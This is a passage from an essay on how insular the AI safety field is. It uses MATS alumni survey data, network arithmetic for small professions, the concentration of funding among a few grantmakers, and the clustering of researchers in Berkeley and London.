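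Some alumni leave AI safety work but have jobs at the AI companies that are the field's best-known employers. Three people in the 2024 survey said they worked on capabilities, though two of them answered too late to be counted in the percentages. According to MATS, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a language model, and another combined pretraining with alignment there. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve safety. Clay's group is larger, at 30 people or about 4.5% of his sample, but some of them may work on neither safety nor capabilities. None of these counts shows whether outsiders are more likely than insiders to leave safety work in this way, as defenders of narrow recruitment fear.

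The 2024 extension scholars also show why inferring loyalty from a list of employers is risky. Most hoped to join a leading AI company, but five months later MATS could find no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person had joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. Many of the others were doing independent research or a doctorate, or looking for work. They may have stayed among safety non-profits and their funders because the companies hadn't hired them, rather than because they preferred to be around effective altruists.

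### Whether any small profession looks like this

Defenders can reply that every small profession is full of people who trained together, recommend one another and meet at the same events. If each person in a field of 1,000, roughly the size of AI safety in 2025, knew 40 others chosen at random, two strangers would have about an 80% chance of sharing an acquaintance. In a field of 100,000 where each person also knew 40 others, the chance would be under 2%. Real acquaintances cluster by city and subject, so the exact figures mean little, but people in a small field will often have acquaintances in common whatever they believe.

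The reply explains much of the evidence. Newcomers to any specialised trade need a supervisor, a reference and some colleagues, and a good programme provides them. In the 2024 survey, 46% of MATS alumni still wanted more introductions to collaborators and 39% wanted job recommendations. Outsiders probably need such help most, because insiders often have it before they apply. If ARENA dropped its integration goal, participants who arrived in London knowing nobody would probably be worse off.

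The field's small size explains its concentrated funding less well. There are far fewer scholars of Hittite than AI safety researchers, and they presumably all know each other too. But many universities and museums in several countries pay their salaries, so one sceptical donor couldn't end many careers. In AI safety, the same few grantmakers have funded training programmes, the groups that send people to them and many of the researchers who complete them. A newcomer who disagrees with those funders about which risks matter has fewer places to go than a Hittite scholar who has fallen out with one department. The field may depend on these grantmakers because few others are willing to fund it, but that doesn't reduce the dependence.

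Size also doesn't explain why so much of the contact happens in two cities. Some extension scholars worried about American visas, the shortage of jobs outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and the lack of a local research community in countries such as India. Anyone who can move to Berkeley or London gains colleagues quickly, and probably makes friends in the older networks too. Those who stay at home keep their old contacts, which people who want a broader field say they value, but they miss the shared lunches, chance meetings and nearby mentors. Nearly half of the 2024 extension scholars worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons, and MATS concluded that it should do more to connect them with the rest.
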